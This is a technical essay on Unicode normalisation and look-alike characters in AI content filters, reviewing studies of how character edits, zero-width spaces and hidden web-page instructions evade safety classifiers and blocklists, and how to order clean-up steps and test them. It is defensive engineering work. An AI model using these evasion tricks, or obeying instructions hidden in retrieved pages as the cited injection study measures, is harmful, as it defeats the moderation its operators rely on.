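3. Replace each character with its prototype, a character or short sequence that represents a group of look-alikes. The prototypes are in a data file called confusables.txt, and a character that isn't in the file is its own prototype.
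4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. If the ö in schön is the Cyrillic ӧ, the first step splits it into Cyrillic о and U+0308. The second step deletes nothing, and the third replaces the Cyrillic о with a Latin o. The resulting skeleton is s, c, h, o, U+0308, n, which is also the skeleton of the Latin word, whether its ö is encoded as one code point or two.

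If a string contains Hebrew, Arabic or another right-to-left script, the program first has to put the characters in the order they appear on screen, because readers compare what is displayed. The stored order can be quite different.

The Consortium says that skeletons are not intended for display, and compares them to hash codes, which are useful only for comparison. The prototype of m is the pair rn, because the two look alike in many fonts, so "modern" and "modem" both have the skeleton "rnodern". A filter that compared skeletons would treat these two ordinary words as the same, and a model that received the skeleton instead of the message would have to infer which one the user wrote. Digits change too, with 1 becoming a lower-case L.

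The damage is worse in other scripts. In an example from the translit documentation, a cleaning function that replaces look-alikes turns "Москва", the Russian name of Moscow, into "mocĸвa", because only some of its letters have Latin look-alikes. This garbling is harmless when the text is only compared with a blocklist entry that has gone through the same function, but it would do harm in a prompt or in a log that a human reviewer has to read.

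Real words from different languages can also share a skeleton, as the Russian сор ("litter") and the English "cop" do. The Consortium acknowledges that its test can match too much, partly because if X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, the test counts X and Z as confusable even if nobody would mistake one for the other. Replacing characters can have a similar effect on trained models. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, found that replacing characters from the full Unicode list increased false accusations against human writers in four of nine detectors.

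Skeletons are also less stable than normalised text, because the Consortium updates the list of look-alikes. An operator who stores the skeletons of a blocklist has to recompute them after every Unicode update, and two components can exchange skeletons only if both use the same version of the list.

### Where the skeleton and NFKC disagree

The skeleton is based on what a character looks like, while NFKC usually preserves which letter it is. This makes no difference for most characters, but it does for the long s (ſ, U+017F), an old form of s that resembles an f. German printers once used it at the start of words, writing schön as "ſchön". NFKC turns this into "schön", which matches the list, but the skeleton replaces the ſ with an f, and the resulting "fchön" doesn't match.

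paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, compared the two systems for single characters that resemble a Latin letter or digit. Besides the long s, the conflicts are 16 variants of the capital I, seven of the digit 0 and seven of the digit 1. A full-width capital I, for example, has the prototype l, but NFKC makes it an ordinary I. In Unicode 16.0, NFKC already dealt with another 766 of the characters in the list, which left 605 that only the look-alike data could catch.

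The skeleton gives the plain I and the plain digit 1 the same prototype as their variants, so these conflicts aren't errors in it. They cause trouble when a developer uses the data file to correct text. The program then turns "teſt" into "teft" and replaces a stylised 1 in an account number with a letter. If NFKC runs before the lookup, the 31 characters are already ordinary letters and digits, and the conflicting entries never apply.

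The list also has gaps. In another comparison, paultendo's *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* measured the similarity between images of characters. Nearly half of the 793 resemble l, i or j, which have many lookalikes because they are little more than vertical strokes. Many come from scripts that most users will never see, such as Nabataean, so the gap is probably smaller in practice. Two strings can still look the same but have different skeletons.

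None of the five operations covers split Chinese characters. Writers can split a character into components that are characters themselves, and Unicode has no rule that joins them again. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models as moderators on Chinese text with split characters or look-alikes from other scripts. The models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original text, allowing more harmful messages and blocking more harmless ones. The researchers advise against blocking text merely because it looks unusual, since dialect writing, mixed scripts and playful typography look unusual too.

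## How much does cleaning the text help in measured tests?

A blocklist filter that applies NFC to both its list and the messages will find either spelling of schön. The effect of cleaning on a trained model is harder to predict, because the model may already classify text with unusual spellings correctly, or cleaning may remove information it uses.

Several research groups have measured how much cleaning the text helps trained models. Most tested English text with added marks, invisible characters and look-alikes, not equivalent spellings. Few of the models were safety classifiers, so the results only indirectly indicate how much a filter would gain.

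### Twelve Unicode edits to a decision model

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested Laya, an open model that receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. A safety classifier can work the same way, with "allowed" and "disallowed" as the options, but Khan and P used tasks such as judging the sentiment of a customer's comment. A language model wrote the 566 test texts, 120 of which belong to a multilingual set.

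The researchers altered every text with each of twelve Unicode edits, including invisible characters, full-width letters, Greek look-alikes and combining accents. Their fine-tuned version of Laya answers 87.1% of the unaltered texts correctly, or about 493, and they counted how many of those it got wrong after each edit. The table gives the average loss of correct answers over the twelve edits.

| Clean-up before the model | Fine-tuned Laya | Released Laya |
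|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 36.2% |
| Narrow | 23.7% | 25.2% |
| Broad | 1.5% | 2.3% |

The narrow clean-up deletes zero-width spaces, replaces Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words and drops sentences that resemble injected instructions. Khan and P designed it to counter other alterations, and recorded a hash of its code before testing the twelve edits to show that they had not adjusted it afterwards. The broad clean-up applies NFKC, deletes invisible format and control characters, removes combining accents after Latin letters, and replaces both Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes. They also wrote this clean-up before seeing any results, but with the list of edits in mind.

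Much of the gap between 23.7% and 1.5% therefore comes from what the rules' authors knew. Such rules can repair nearly everything they cover, but they miss whatever their authors didn't think of. This problem affects look-alikes but not equivalent spellings, all of which NFC handles.

Combining accents alone made the fine-tuned model lose 12.4% of its right answers, or about 61 texts. That is well below the average for individual edits, whose losses ranged from under 3% to over 70%. Added accents probably do less damage because they leave the letters in place. Across 16 kinds of character edit, those that added more tokens generally caused larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. This doesn't prove that the extra tokens cause the errors, because edits that add more tokens usually also change more of the text.

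The 12.4% is the closest figure in the study to the effect of a decomposed ö. However, the accents in the study were on English words, where they don't belong, and the model has rarely seen the result in any form, whereas a decomposed schön is a correctly spelt word in a rare encoding. The loss from decomposed letters could be smaller if the model recognises the o and the rest of the word, or larger if a text contains many such letters.

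Khan and P tested the broad clean-up only as a whole, so the study doesn't show how much NFKC contributed. NFKC can also interfere with accent removal. If it runs first, it joins o and U+0308 into ö, and a later step that deletes only separate combining marks will leave the ö unchanged. A developer who copies the design should decompose the text before deleting marks.

### Training on altered text instead

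An operator could also leave the input alone and train the model to cope with altered text. Khan and P fine-tuned Laya on 761 extra examples that contained injected instructions, irrelevant filler, typing errors, look-alike characters or zero-width spaces. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same number of unaltered extra examples.

According to the paper's summary, this training reduced the damage caused by character edits from 25% to 20%. Those figures average the twelve Unicode edits with tests that add irrelevant filler to the text, and the filler tests account for most of the improvement. For the Unicode edits alone, the damage fell only 3.0 percentage points, from 34.7% to 31.7%. The same training reduced the success rate of newly worded injected instructions from 33% to 3%. The model apparently learned to ignore this kind of sentence, but learning to read one unusual character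 did little to help it read others.

Khan and P also tried to detect altered texts by checking whether the model's answer was stable. One check deletes the names of the options from the text and measures how much the model's probabilities change. For Unicode edits and filler, it had a 46% chance of rating a successful alteration as more suspicious than an unaltered text (an AUROC of 0.46), compared with 50% for guessing. This failure is unsurprising, since a text with unusual characters may not mention any option.

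The model's own uncertainty was a better signal, with an AUROC of about 0.85. But when Khan and P set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on familiar tasks, the rate was 15% on an unfamiliar task and on texts in other languages. An operator who used this signal to withhold doubtful answers would therefore withhold many correct ones, and probably more of them in languages that weren't used to set the threshold.

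### Should the training data be cleaned too?

A developer who cleans incoming text might expect to clean the training data in the same way. *DeBERTa-ConPara* compared the possibilities for a detector of AI-written English text. The researchers trained one model on cleaned text and another on raw text, then tested each with and without cleaning the input. (They repeated the comparison with an extra set of hand-designed features, which never helped.)

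The scores below are from tests on RAID, a public benchmark that contains texts in twelve versions, one unaltered and eleven altered. Each score is the percentage of AI-written texts that the detector caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts.

| Training text | Input text | All versions | Unaltered | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
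| Cleaned | Raw | 79.5% | 95.3% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% | 97.2% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Cleaning the training data removed many of the examples the model could have learned from. When a program restores letters that someone had replaced with look-alikes, the result is the original text. The training set already contained that text, so deduplication discarded the copy. In a sample of 1,892 RAID rows, only 1,223 distinct texts remained after cleaning, a loss of 35.4%.

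The researchers attribute the loss to three of the twelve versions, those with look-alikes, zero-width spaces and extra white space. If all versions were equally common, these three would be only 25%. Inserted paragraph breaks probably account for most of the rest, because the clean-up also collapses white space, and after clean-up the detector scored exactly the same on that version as on unaltered text.

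Cleaning removed look-alike characters and zero-width spaces from one model's training text, and that model failed almost completely on raw input that contained them. The model trained on raw text had examples of both in its training data and caught most of the altered texts even without cleaning. Cleaning its input turned the remaining difficult cases into ordinary text, which explains why raw training with cleaned input gave the best result.

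The evidence for cleaning the input is stronger than the evidence for training on raw text. Each pair of rows with the same training text uses a single trained model, so differences between training runs can't explain the rise from 79.5% to 94.5%. With cleaned input, training on raw text beat training on cleaned text by only 2.1 points, and that comparison uses two separate runs. Three runs of another configuration, with different random starting values, differed by up to 10.7 points. For the models with extra features, the advantage of raw training text was 7.3 points, but cleaning also left those models with fewer examples.

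Operators can usually give cleaned input to a model trained on raw text without retraining it. The model in this experiment had already seen plenty of ordinary English, which is what cleaned input looks like. For the same reason, NFC should suit a German classifier, since most German training text already uses the composed ö. The full clean-up from *DeBERTa-ConPara* would not, because it deletes marks and would turn many German words into words the classifier had learned with a different meaning. An English test can't reveal this problem, and none of the eleven alterations in RAID adds a combining mark, so the step that removes marks had few to remove.

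### An earlier pipeline at Facebook

Social networks had to deal with altered text before chatbots were common. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline that cleans text for a Facebook classifier, which looks for English posts that beg for likes or comments. The researchers found ten kinds of alteration in these posts, including accented letters in English words, and wrote rules for some of them. The rules remove characters inserted between the letters of a word and use Unicode's list of look-alikes to restore plain letters.

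The table shows how well classifiers built on FastText separated such posts from others, again measured by AUROC. FastText represents words using short sequences of letters.

| Method | Unaltered posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| Training on altered posts, no cleaning | 0.786 | 0.649 |
| Cleaning | 0.792 | 0.751 |
| Training on altered posts and cleaning | 0.787 | 0.750 |

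Cleaning recovered about three quarters of the loss for the FastText classifiers. Training on altered posts recovered less than a tenth, even though those posts contained the same kinds of alteration as the test. Training on altered text helped a great deal in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, perhaps because its detector learned from about 1.5 million texts, while each FastText classifier learned from about 10,000 posts. Cleaning helped less with BERT, a larger language model, where it raised the score on altered posts from 0.612 to 0.649.

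Bhalerao and colleagues chose an alteration at random for each word, so it is unclear from the results how much of the gain came from accented letters. They applied the rules to both the training and test posts, so their pipeline is closest to the first row of the *DeBERTa-ConPara* table, where cleaning both sets worked nearly as well as the best combination.

### Why averages can mislead

In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, cleaning the input of the model trained on raw text raised the overall score by 2.8 points. Nearly all of that gain came from two of the twelve versions: the score rose 11 points for look-alikes and 23 points for zero-width spaces. The score fell by between 0.09 and 0.24 points on nine of the other versions. Those nine include texts with synonyms, misspellings and missing articles, changes that no Unicode operation can reverse.

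The researchers found the same pattern in Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that works differently and has no classifier trained for the task. Cleaning raised its AUROC from 0.604 to 0.875 for zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 for look-alikes, but hardly changed it for the other ten versions. *NormDetect* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, also found that cleaning did not change how many paraphrased or misspelt texts a detector caught.

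The average gain therefore depends heavily on which alterations the researchers include. If half of RAID's versions had used look-alikes or invisible characters, the same clean-up would have produced a much larger average gain. An operator can't use such an average to estimate the benefit for a filter without knowing how often each alteration occurs in that filter's traffic.

Some AI systems search the web and pass extracts from pages to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. A page can contain hidden instructions that the model then follows. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tests this with 6,200 pages in the style of social media and five ways of hiding instructions, only one of which uses unusual characters. One of the defences, which the paper calls normalisation, applies NFKC and strips control characters.

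| Where the instruction is hidden | No defence | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Text with zero-width characters | 23.2% | 7.8% |
| Hidden sections of a page | 34.0% | 33.1% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 29.3% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| Average | 24.9% | 21.3% |

The figures measure how often the model followed the hidden instruction. About 85% of the improvement in the average comes from the first row. The instructions in the other rows consist mostly of ordinary characters, so Guo and Wei needed a different defence, which removes hidden parts of the page. With all their defences combined, the average fell to 4.7%.

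Stripping must have produced the reduction for zero-width characters, because NFKC leaves them in place. The tokeniser comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues is a clearer example of NFKC's effect, since the one model with NFKC lost far less accuracy than the others on full-width and other styled letters. Neither result is evidence about NFC or diacritics, although the step tested was called "normalisation" in both cases.

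*When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) found that added marks can still affect systems that turn a message into an image and read it as a person would, although this approach seems more general because it doesn't depend on the stored code points. For equivalent spellings, rendering also gives a filter no advantage over NFC, which makes them identical with much less computation.

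### What does cleaning cost?

Cleaning takes very little time. In Guo and Wei's system, a typical question took 1,005 milliseconds from start to finish, and normalisation added 5 milliseconds, or just under 0.5%. For the slowest questions, it added about 10 milliseconds to 2,080. The system spends most of that time finding pages and writing an answer. The relative increase would be larger for a blocklist filter that finishes in a few milliseconds, but users would hardly notice the extra time.

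Khan and P also found almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. With the broad clean-up, the fine-tuned model's accuracy changed by 0.0 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to +0.5), and the released model's fell by 0.4 points. This is reassuring for sorting comments by sentiment, because even if the clean-up alters a word, the rest of the sentence usually shows whether a customer is pleased. It is weaker evidence that the clean-up is harmless for a filter that must distinguish words such as schön and schon.

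A more thorough clean-up can do worse than a modest one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* compared two ways of replacing look-alikes before running a detector of AI-written text, using either a hand-picked table of 47 pairs or Unicode's full list. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the small table. But the small table, combined with NFKC and the removal of zero-width characters, restored detection of texts with look-alikes to between 86% and 104% of its normal level, while the full list did not restore it.

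This is probably because the full list also changes ordinary letters such as m, so the trained model receives misspelt English. The share of suspicious characters that a clean-up removes is therefore a poor measure of its quality. The operator needs to check the filter's decisions on both altered and unaltered messages.

In the same study, removing zero-width characters cut one simple detector's false positive rate on human-written text from 98.5% to 1.0%. A safety classifier could also wrongly flag harmless text that a user has copied from a web page if it contains these characters. Cleaning can therefore protect innocent users as well as catch more prohibited messages.

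### Safety classifiers and languages with marks

Only a few measurements involve safety classifiers in languages that need diacritics. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a small Polish classifier with five categories, including hate, crime and self-harm. They tested six alterations on 520 harmful prompts and counted how many of the classifier's 2,600 yes-or-no decisions (five per prompt) changed.

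| Alteration | Decisions changed without cleaning | Decisions changed with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Polish marks removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Look-alikes | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Extra spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Several alterations together | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Removing the Polish marks changed about 68 of the 2,600 decisions, fewer than any other alteration. The clean-up made no difference because Górski and colleagues chose not to restore missing marks. A program can't determine from a single word which marks the writer left out, and the classifier already worked well without them.

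A trained classifier can apparently handle missing marks much better than a Polish blocklist could. But the researchers trained this one partly on text with altered marks and look-alikes, so another classifier might do worse. They describe the test as partly a closed loop, because the clean-up reverses alterations they made themselves. All 520 prompts are harmful, so the test can't measure whether missing marks cause false alarms in innocent messages. It also didn't include decomposed text. A decomposed ó still contains its accent, which the classifier might process correctly, ignore or treat as noise.

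*Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026), a study of converting informal writing into pronunciations, includes a test of a moderation model that OpenAI offers to developers. The researchers submitted 18,373 sentences in English, Korean and Vietnamese, first as originally written and then in standard spelling. Standardising the spelling changed whether the model flagged a sentence in 385 cases (2.1%). The share of flagged sentences rose from 7.02% to 7.63%, so about 248 sentences gained a flag and about 137 lost one.

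The paper's "normalization" replaces informal spellings with standard ones, which is a much larger change than converting a string to NFC. The result still shows that a moderation service can respond to how people write a sentence, and that rewriting the sentence doesn't always make the service stricter. The overall rate hides part of this effect, because sentences that gain a flag offset those that lose one. This is clearest in Korean, where the flagged rate rose only from 12.86% to 12.90%, which could mean that hardly any decisions changed or that changes in both directions nearly cancelled out.

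In *MUTEX*, the study closest to a test of NFC, Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026) trained a model to mark toxic words in Urdu posts, news articles and video comments. They first converted the text to NFC and then removed optional vowel signs. NFC affects Urdu letters such as آ, which can also be stored as a plain alef (ا) followed by a combining mark.

The researchers removed individual steps to measure how much each contributed. The complete model had an F1 score of 60%, which combines the share of marked words that are toxic with the share of toxic words that the model finds. The score fell by 1.8% without Unicode normalisation and by 1.0% without the step for diacritics, so both effects are small but not negligible.

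The paper gives the total benefit of preparing the text as 8.2% in one place and 6.2% in another, so its figures aren't precise enough to establish a difference of 1.8%. The model uses XLM-RoBERTa, whose SentencePiece tokeniser may already merge equivalent spellings. In that case, an earlier NFC step could help only indirectly, for example by making the word boundaries in the training labels more consistent. Arshad and colleagues used ordinary posts rather than composed and decomposed copies of the same text, so the result also depends on how many decomposed letters those posts contained.

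None of these studies measures the effect of NFC alone on a deployed safety filter in a language that uses diacritics. The Urdu experiment tests the normalisation step separately, but on a research model. OpenAI's moderation model is a deployed service, but the test of it changes the spelling itself. Nobody has published how often a classifier's decision changes when it receives different tokens for the two forms of schön.

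## Where should normalisation sit, and how can it be tested?

A filter should normalise text before checking it, and no later component should change the text in a way that could alter the result of the check. This is an old rule in software security. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the mistake of validating input before canonicalising it (converting it to a single standard form).

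The entry's example is a program that accepts a file path only if it begins with the name of a safe folder, and resolves the path afterwards. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a path can begin with the right name and still lead outside that folder. The program should resolve the path first and then check the result. A blocklist filter has the same flaw if it checks the raw message and a later component converts the message to NFC.

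OpenSSF's Python guide *pyscg-0044* includes an easily overlooked version of the mistake, in which the program normalises text only for its log. An operator investigating a missed "schön" will find the word in the log exactly as it appears on the blocklist, with no sign of why the filter passed it. The log should therefore record the code points that the filter compared.

### The order of the steps

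| Step | Reason for its position |
|---|---|
| 1. Decode the bytes into code points | Normalisation works on code points |
| 2. Reject malformed UTF-8 | Components may interpret malformed bytes differently |
| 3. Normalise | Later steps have fewer variants to handle |
| 4. Remove invisible characters, if the operator has chosen to | Removal can create a listed word, so it must precede the check |
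| 5. Fold case | Folding works best on text that is already normalised |
| 6. Normalise again | Steps 4 and 5 can leave text unnormalised |
| 7. Compare with the blocklist | Nothing changes the filter's text after this |

**Decoding.** The filter has to undo exactly the same layers of encoding as the rest of the system. MITRE warns against decoding the same input twice. For example, a user might ask what `&#246;`, the HTML code for ö, means in a web page. A web form may send the code as `&amp;#246;`. Decoding this once restores what the user typed, but decoding it twice produces ö, and the question no longer makes sense.

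Some byte sequences are not valid UTF-8, but decoders differ in which of these they accept. According to unicodebook's *Unicode issues*, some functions in an old version of PHP accepted a two-byte sequence that the standard forbids, while others used a strict decoder. A filter and a model's software may therefore get different text if they decode the same bytes separately. It is safer to decode once, with a strict decoder, and give every component the result.

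A system that can't reject a whole message can replace the malformed bytes with U+FFFD, which software displays as a question mark in a diamond. It should not silently delete them, because that joins the text on either side. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025), a study of malformed text in language models, quotes the Unicode standard's warning that the joined text can take on a new meaning.

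**Normalising again.** Suppose the blocklist contains schön in NFC, and a message has a zero-width space (U+200B) between the o and its dots.

| After this step | Code points for the fourth letter | Matches schön? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | U+006F U+200B U+0308 | No |
| Normalising to NFC | U+006F U+200B U+0308 | No |
| Removing invisible characters | U+006F U+0308 | No |
| Folding case | U+006F U+0308 | No |
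| Normalising to NFC again | U+00F6 | Yes |

The first normalisation changes nothing because the zero-width space separates the letter from its mark. Removing the space leaves a decomposed ö, which only the final step composes. A developer who tests each step separately may miss this fault, since each step works correctly on its own.

If the filter uses only NFC, the first normalisation rarely changes the final result. It matters more with NFKC, which turns the superscript ᴮ into an ordinary B that case folding can then convert to b.

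The published order for translit's guardrail function starts with NFKC, removes accents before zero-width characters, and lists no later normalisation. This works for an ö whose dots are separated from the o by a zero-width character, because the accent step removes the dots. But the letters of a Korean syllable aren't accents, so if a zero-width character separated them, they would still be separate code points at the end. A developer who adopts this order should add a final NFC step to recombine them.

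Normalising twice costs little. According to Mark Davis's *NFC FAQ*, it may even be faster than converting to lower case on typical text.

### Preparing the blocklist

The blocklist has to go through the same steps as the messages, with the same library and settings. The filter should keep the operator's original entries and build the processed list from them each time it starts, so that an operator who changes a setting doesn't have to remember to update the list.

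The program should report any entry that processing has changed greatly. An entry that consists only of invisible characters, perhaps pasted in by accident, becomes an empty string. In most programming languages, a search for an empty string succeeds in every text, so the filter would block every message. Two entries can also become identical, which is harmless unless they have different policies.

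Regular expressions need separate treatment. A developer can safely convert a pattern to NFC before compiling it, but should not fold its case, because that would turn `\W` (a non-word character) into `\w` (a word character). NFKC is also risky because it turns a full-width question mark into an ordinary one, which is a regex operator. Most regex engines have a setting that ignores case without altering the pattern.

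### Which text should the model read?

The filter can read a cleaned copy while the model reads the original message, or both can read the same cleaned text. Using separate copies keeps the user's wording intact for the model, but the filter then approves a text that the model never receives. Sharing one cleaned text avoids this mismatch, but the model loses everything the clean-up removes.

Negi and Beshane (2026), in *PerceptFence*, measured what is lost when the filter and the model use the same text. PerceptFence, a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, applies NFKC, replaces look-alikes and removes secrets such as passwords before the text reaches the model. In a test on 480 artificial screens, it removed 91.8% of the secrets and personal details that text recognition had picked up. On three types of screen kept out of development, it removed 97.4% but kept only 76.3%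 of the words or codes needed for the user's task.

Most of that loss probably comes from the redaction rules rather than NFKC, but the study doesn't measure their effects separately. The loss is still a reason to avoid giving a model text that was prepared for matching.

*IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*, a rule for Java programmers from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes NFKC as often the most suitable form for validating input. The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text. Both recommendations make sense if the filter checks an NFKC copy and the model receives an NFC copy, because the filter only has to produce a decision, while the model needs the text itself.

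A good default is to convert the text to NFC for both the filter and the model, and to apply NFKC, mark removal or look-alike replacement only to an extra copy for the filter. Equivalent spellings then can't cause a mismatch between the two, and the model still receives every accent, and 10² rather than 102.

The operator should convert the model's text to NFC explicitly. Most of the tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared apply neither NFC nor NFKC, although translit assumes that modern tokenisers already apply one of them.

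NFC occasionally removes information a user needs. A programmer may ask why two file names that look alike don't match, and NFC erases the difference between them. It can also stop an assistant from opening a file. If a Linux disk stores schön.txt in decomposed form and the model requests the composed name, the system will usually report that the file doesn't exist. A tool that opens files should therefore use the exact stored name, for example by giving the model a short identifier for each file. Code, passwords and digitally signed text also need their original bytes.

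The lossy copy still leaves a mismatch, which can cause errors in both directions:

- The filter can block a harmless message because clean-up has turned an innocent word into a listed one, as when mark removal makes schon and schön identical.
- The filter can also approve a message after deleting something that the model reads. Invisible tag characters are the clearest case, because each corresponds to an ordinary letter or symbol and a model may be able to interpret them.

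Checking the NFC text as well as the lossy copy helps with blocklists and classifiers. If a message contains invisible characters that a model might read, the operator should remove them from both versions or block the message, with exceptions for flag emojis and the joiners that some languages need.

### Normalising at every entrance

The Unicode Consortium describes two ways to make a system treat equivalent text alike. Every component can handle all equivalent spellings, or the system can check that text is in one normal form where it enters, convert it if necessary, and have every component preserve that form. The second approach is more practical for an AI system, because a tokeniser or a hash table treats equivalent spellings as different unless they are normalised first.

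The standard also allows a system to reject text that isn't in the chosen form. That may suit a link between two programs, but a chat service should convert the text instead, because rejecting it would block many innocent messages.

Text can reach the prompt without passing through the user's message box, since a system may insert it directly from retrieved documents, uploaded PDFs or web search results. PDF extraction and file lists are also likely sources of decomposed letters. If the filter blocks a sentence when someone types it but misses the same sentence in a file, the system is probably not normalising text from files.

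The safest place for a check is after the system has assembled the whole prompt, because joining normalised strings can produce unnormalised text. The operator may also want to check each source separately, so that a blocked phrase in one retrieved page doesn't block the user's entire request.

The system should also normalise the model's replies before checking them. A model can produce decomposed letters when it repeats a user's text or quotes a document, and an output filter that expects text that is already normalised may miss them.

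### Text that arrives in pieces

Many services display a reply while the model is still writing it. A token may contain only part of a character, such as the first of the two bytes for ö. Firestone and colleagues prove that decoding such pieces separately can give a different result from decoding them together. Several programs that run language models had this bug, including vLLM and SGLang. Their remedy is to hold text back until its last character is complete. The bug usually produces a U+FFFD in the middle of a word.

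That remedy isn't enough for combining marks. An o is a complete character, so the program may release it before the dots arrive. The Unicode Consortium gives a stricter rule for normalising text in a buffer. The program keeps back the last character with the quick-check value Yes, along with anything after it, because a later mark might still combine with it. Here is how that works when a model produces schön in two pieces:

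| Event | Text released in NFC | Text held back |
|---|---|---|
| "scho" arrives | sch | o |
| U+0308 and "n" arrive | ö | n |
| The reply ends | n | Nothing |

A blocklist filter has to hold back more than this, because it can't match a word until the word is complete, and by then the user would already have seen the first part. If the longest entry has 20 code points, the system must hold back at least the last 19 while it waits for more. A safety classifier usually needs whole sentences, so the delay is longer.

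### Positions that shift during redaction

Some filters replace a listed word with a placeholder instead of blocking the message. Such a filter can replace the wrong characters if it finds the word in a normalised copy and then uses the same position in the original.

In the message "Höhle: schön" ("cave: beautiful"), with each ö decomposed, "schön" occupies positions 8 to 13, counting from zero. In the NFC copy, each ö is one code point instead of two, so "schön" occupies positions 7 to 11. If the program deletes positions 7 to 11 from the original, it removes the space and "scho" but leaves the second pair of dots and the "n". The dots then attach to the preceding character, which may be the closing bracket of the placeholder. Stray marks and leftover letters beside a placeholder are the usual signs of this error.

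The simplest solution is to redact the NFC text and pass it on. If the system has to preserve the original, it needs a table that links positions in the two versions. The position between an o and its dots has no counterpart in the composed text, so the program should extend any redaction to cover the whole letter. Accurate mapping matters even more with a lossy copy, because NFKC and the removal of invisible characters can shift positions much further.

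### Long runs of marks and expanding text

Normalisation may have to sort every mark on a character. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a digit followed by 10,000 diaereses and one dot below. The dot has to move ahead of the diaereses, so the program can't output anything until it has read the entire run. Sorting can also be slow. If a run contains 5,000 marks above the letter followed by 5,000 below, a program that only swaps neighbours needs 25 million swaps. An operator may notice a sudden delay on a message that looks very short.

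Unicode's Stream-Safe Text Format limits runs of combining marks to 30, counted after conversion to NFKD. When a run is longer, the program inserts an invisible character called the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F), which stops marks from moving past it. The result is no longer canonically equivalent to the original, but ordinary text never reaches the limit.

Removing invisible characters undoes this, because it deletes the joiner and restores the long run. A filter can avoid the problem by counting marks before it normalises, skipping any invisible characters it will later delete, and refusing messages that exceed the limit.

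Normalisation, especially NFKC, can also lengthen text, so the filter should enforce its length limit before and after normalising and reject text that exceeds it. Truncating the text is unsafe if the model still receives the full message, because the filter will have checked only the beginning.

### Components with different Unicode versions

Two components can use the same normal form and still disagree about recently added characters if their Unicode versions differ. SEI lists Unicode 4.0 for Java 6, 6.0 for Java 7 and 6.2 for Java 8. These releases are old, but programming languages still often have their own Unicode tables, so updating a separate library in one service doesn't update the tables used elsewhere.

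A mismatch in Unicode versions is hard to find because the components still handle nearly all text correctly. Each component should record its Unicode version when it starts, and an automatic check should report any difference. An operator who processes the blocklist on a laptop and uploads the result needs to include that laptop in the check.

### A published sanitiser that doesn't normalise

Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes a stricter version of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects chat applications to language models. One of its functions prepares untrusted text, such as messages, retrieved documents and the output of tools, before it enters a prompt. Metere lists five steps:

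1. Replace ASCII control characters, except tabs, with U+FFFD.
2. Delete characters that override the direction of writing.
3. Delete five zero-width characters.
4. Add a warning label to lines that begin like a change of speaker.
5. Insert a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, which could otherwise end a quoted block early.

None of these steps normalises the text, so a decomposed schön passes through unchanged. The third step can also create a decomposed schön by deleting a zero-width space between the o and its combining diaeresis.

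This has little effect on the function's own checks, which look for labels and symbols in ASCII. The danger is that a developer may assume "sanitised" text is also normalised and run a blocklist filter on it. Adding a safety classifier might not help. Metere suggests Llama Guard for deeper content checks, but the tokeniser of Llama Guard 3's base model doesn't normalise text.

If a developer adds NFC to this function, it should come at the beginning. The backtick is one of the few ASCII characters with a canonical equivalent, so normalising at the end could produce backticks that the fifth step hadn't checked. NFC is needed again after the third step, for the reason shown in the schön example above.

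A later component that deletes zero-width characters also undoes the protection from the fifth step, because it removes the one the function inserted. An operator should therefore run any general clean-up first and this function last, and give the blocklist filter its own copy of the text.

The range that Metere gives for control characters in the first step includes the line feed, which separates lines. If the program replaced line feeds, the whole text would become a single line and the last two steps would find almost nothing. The code probably makes an exception that the description omits, but anyone who reimplements the function from the paper could introduce this fault.

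All 356 of the framework's tests pass, so if the description of the function is accurate, none of them checks that it turns both spellings of schön into the same text.

### Testing the library and the placement

Testing should start with the normalisation library. The Unicode Consortium publishes NormalizationTest.txt, a file in which each line gives a string and its correct result in all four normalisation forms. The Consortium requires software that claims to normalise to reproduce these results. The operator should check the library version used in the live system against this file, and repeat the check after each update.

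Passing this test doesn't show that the filter calls the library at the right point. To check this, the operator needs to send equivalent messages through the complete system and compare the verdicts. Each sample needs at least three copies, including one in NFC, one in NFD and one with a randomly chosen spelling for each letter, to cover text that is in neither form.

All the copies are the same text under the Unicode standard, so the system has a fault if any copy receives a different verdict. Testers can detect this fault without deciding which verdict is right.

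This method is called metamorphic testing. An ordinary test compares a program's output with a known correct answer, which is often hard to obtain for a classifier. A metamorphic test changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and checks whether it does. Here the expected effect is no change:

verdict(NFC copy) = verdict(NFD copy) = verdict(mixed copy)

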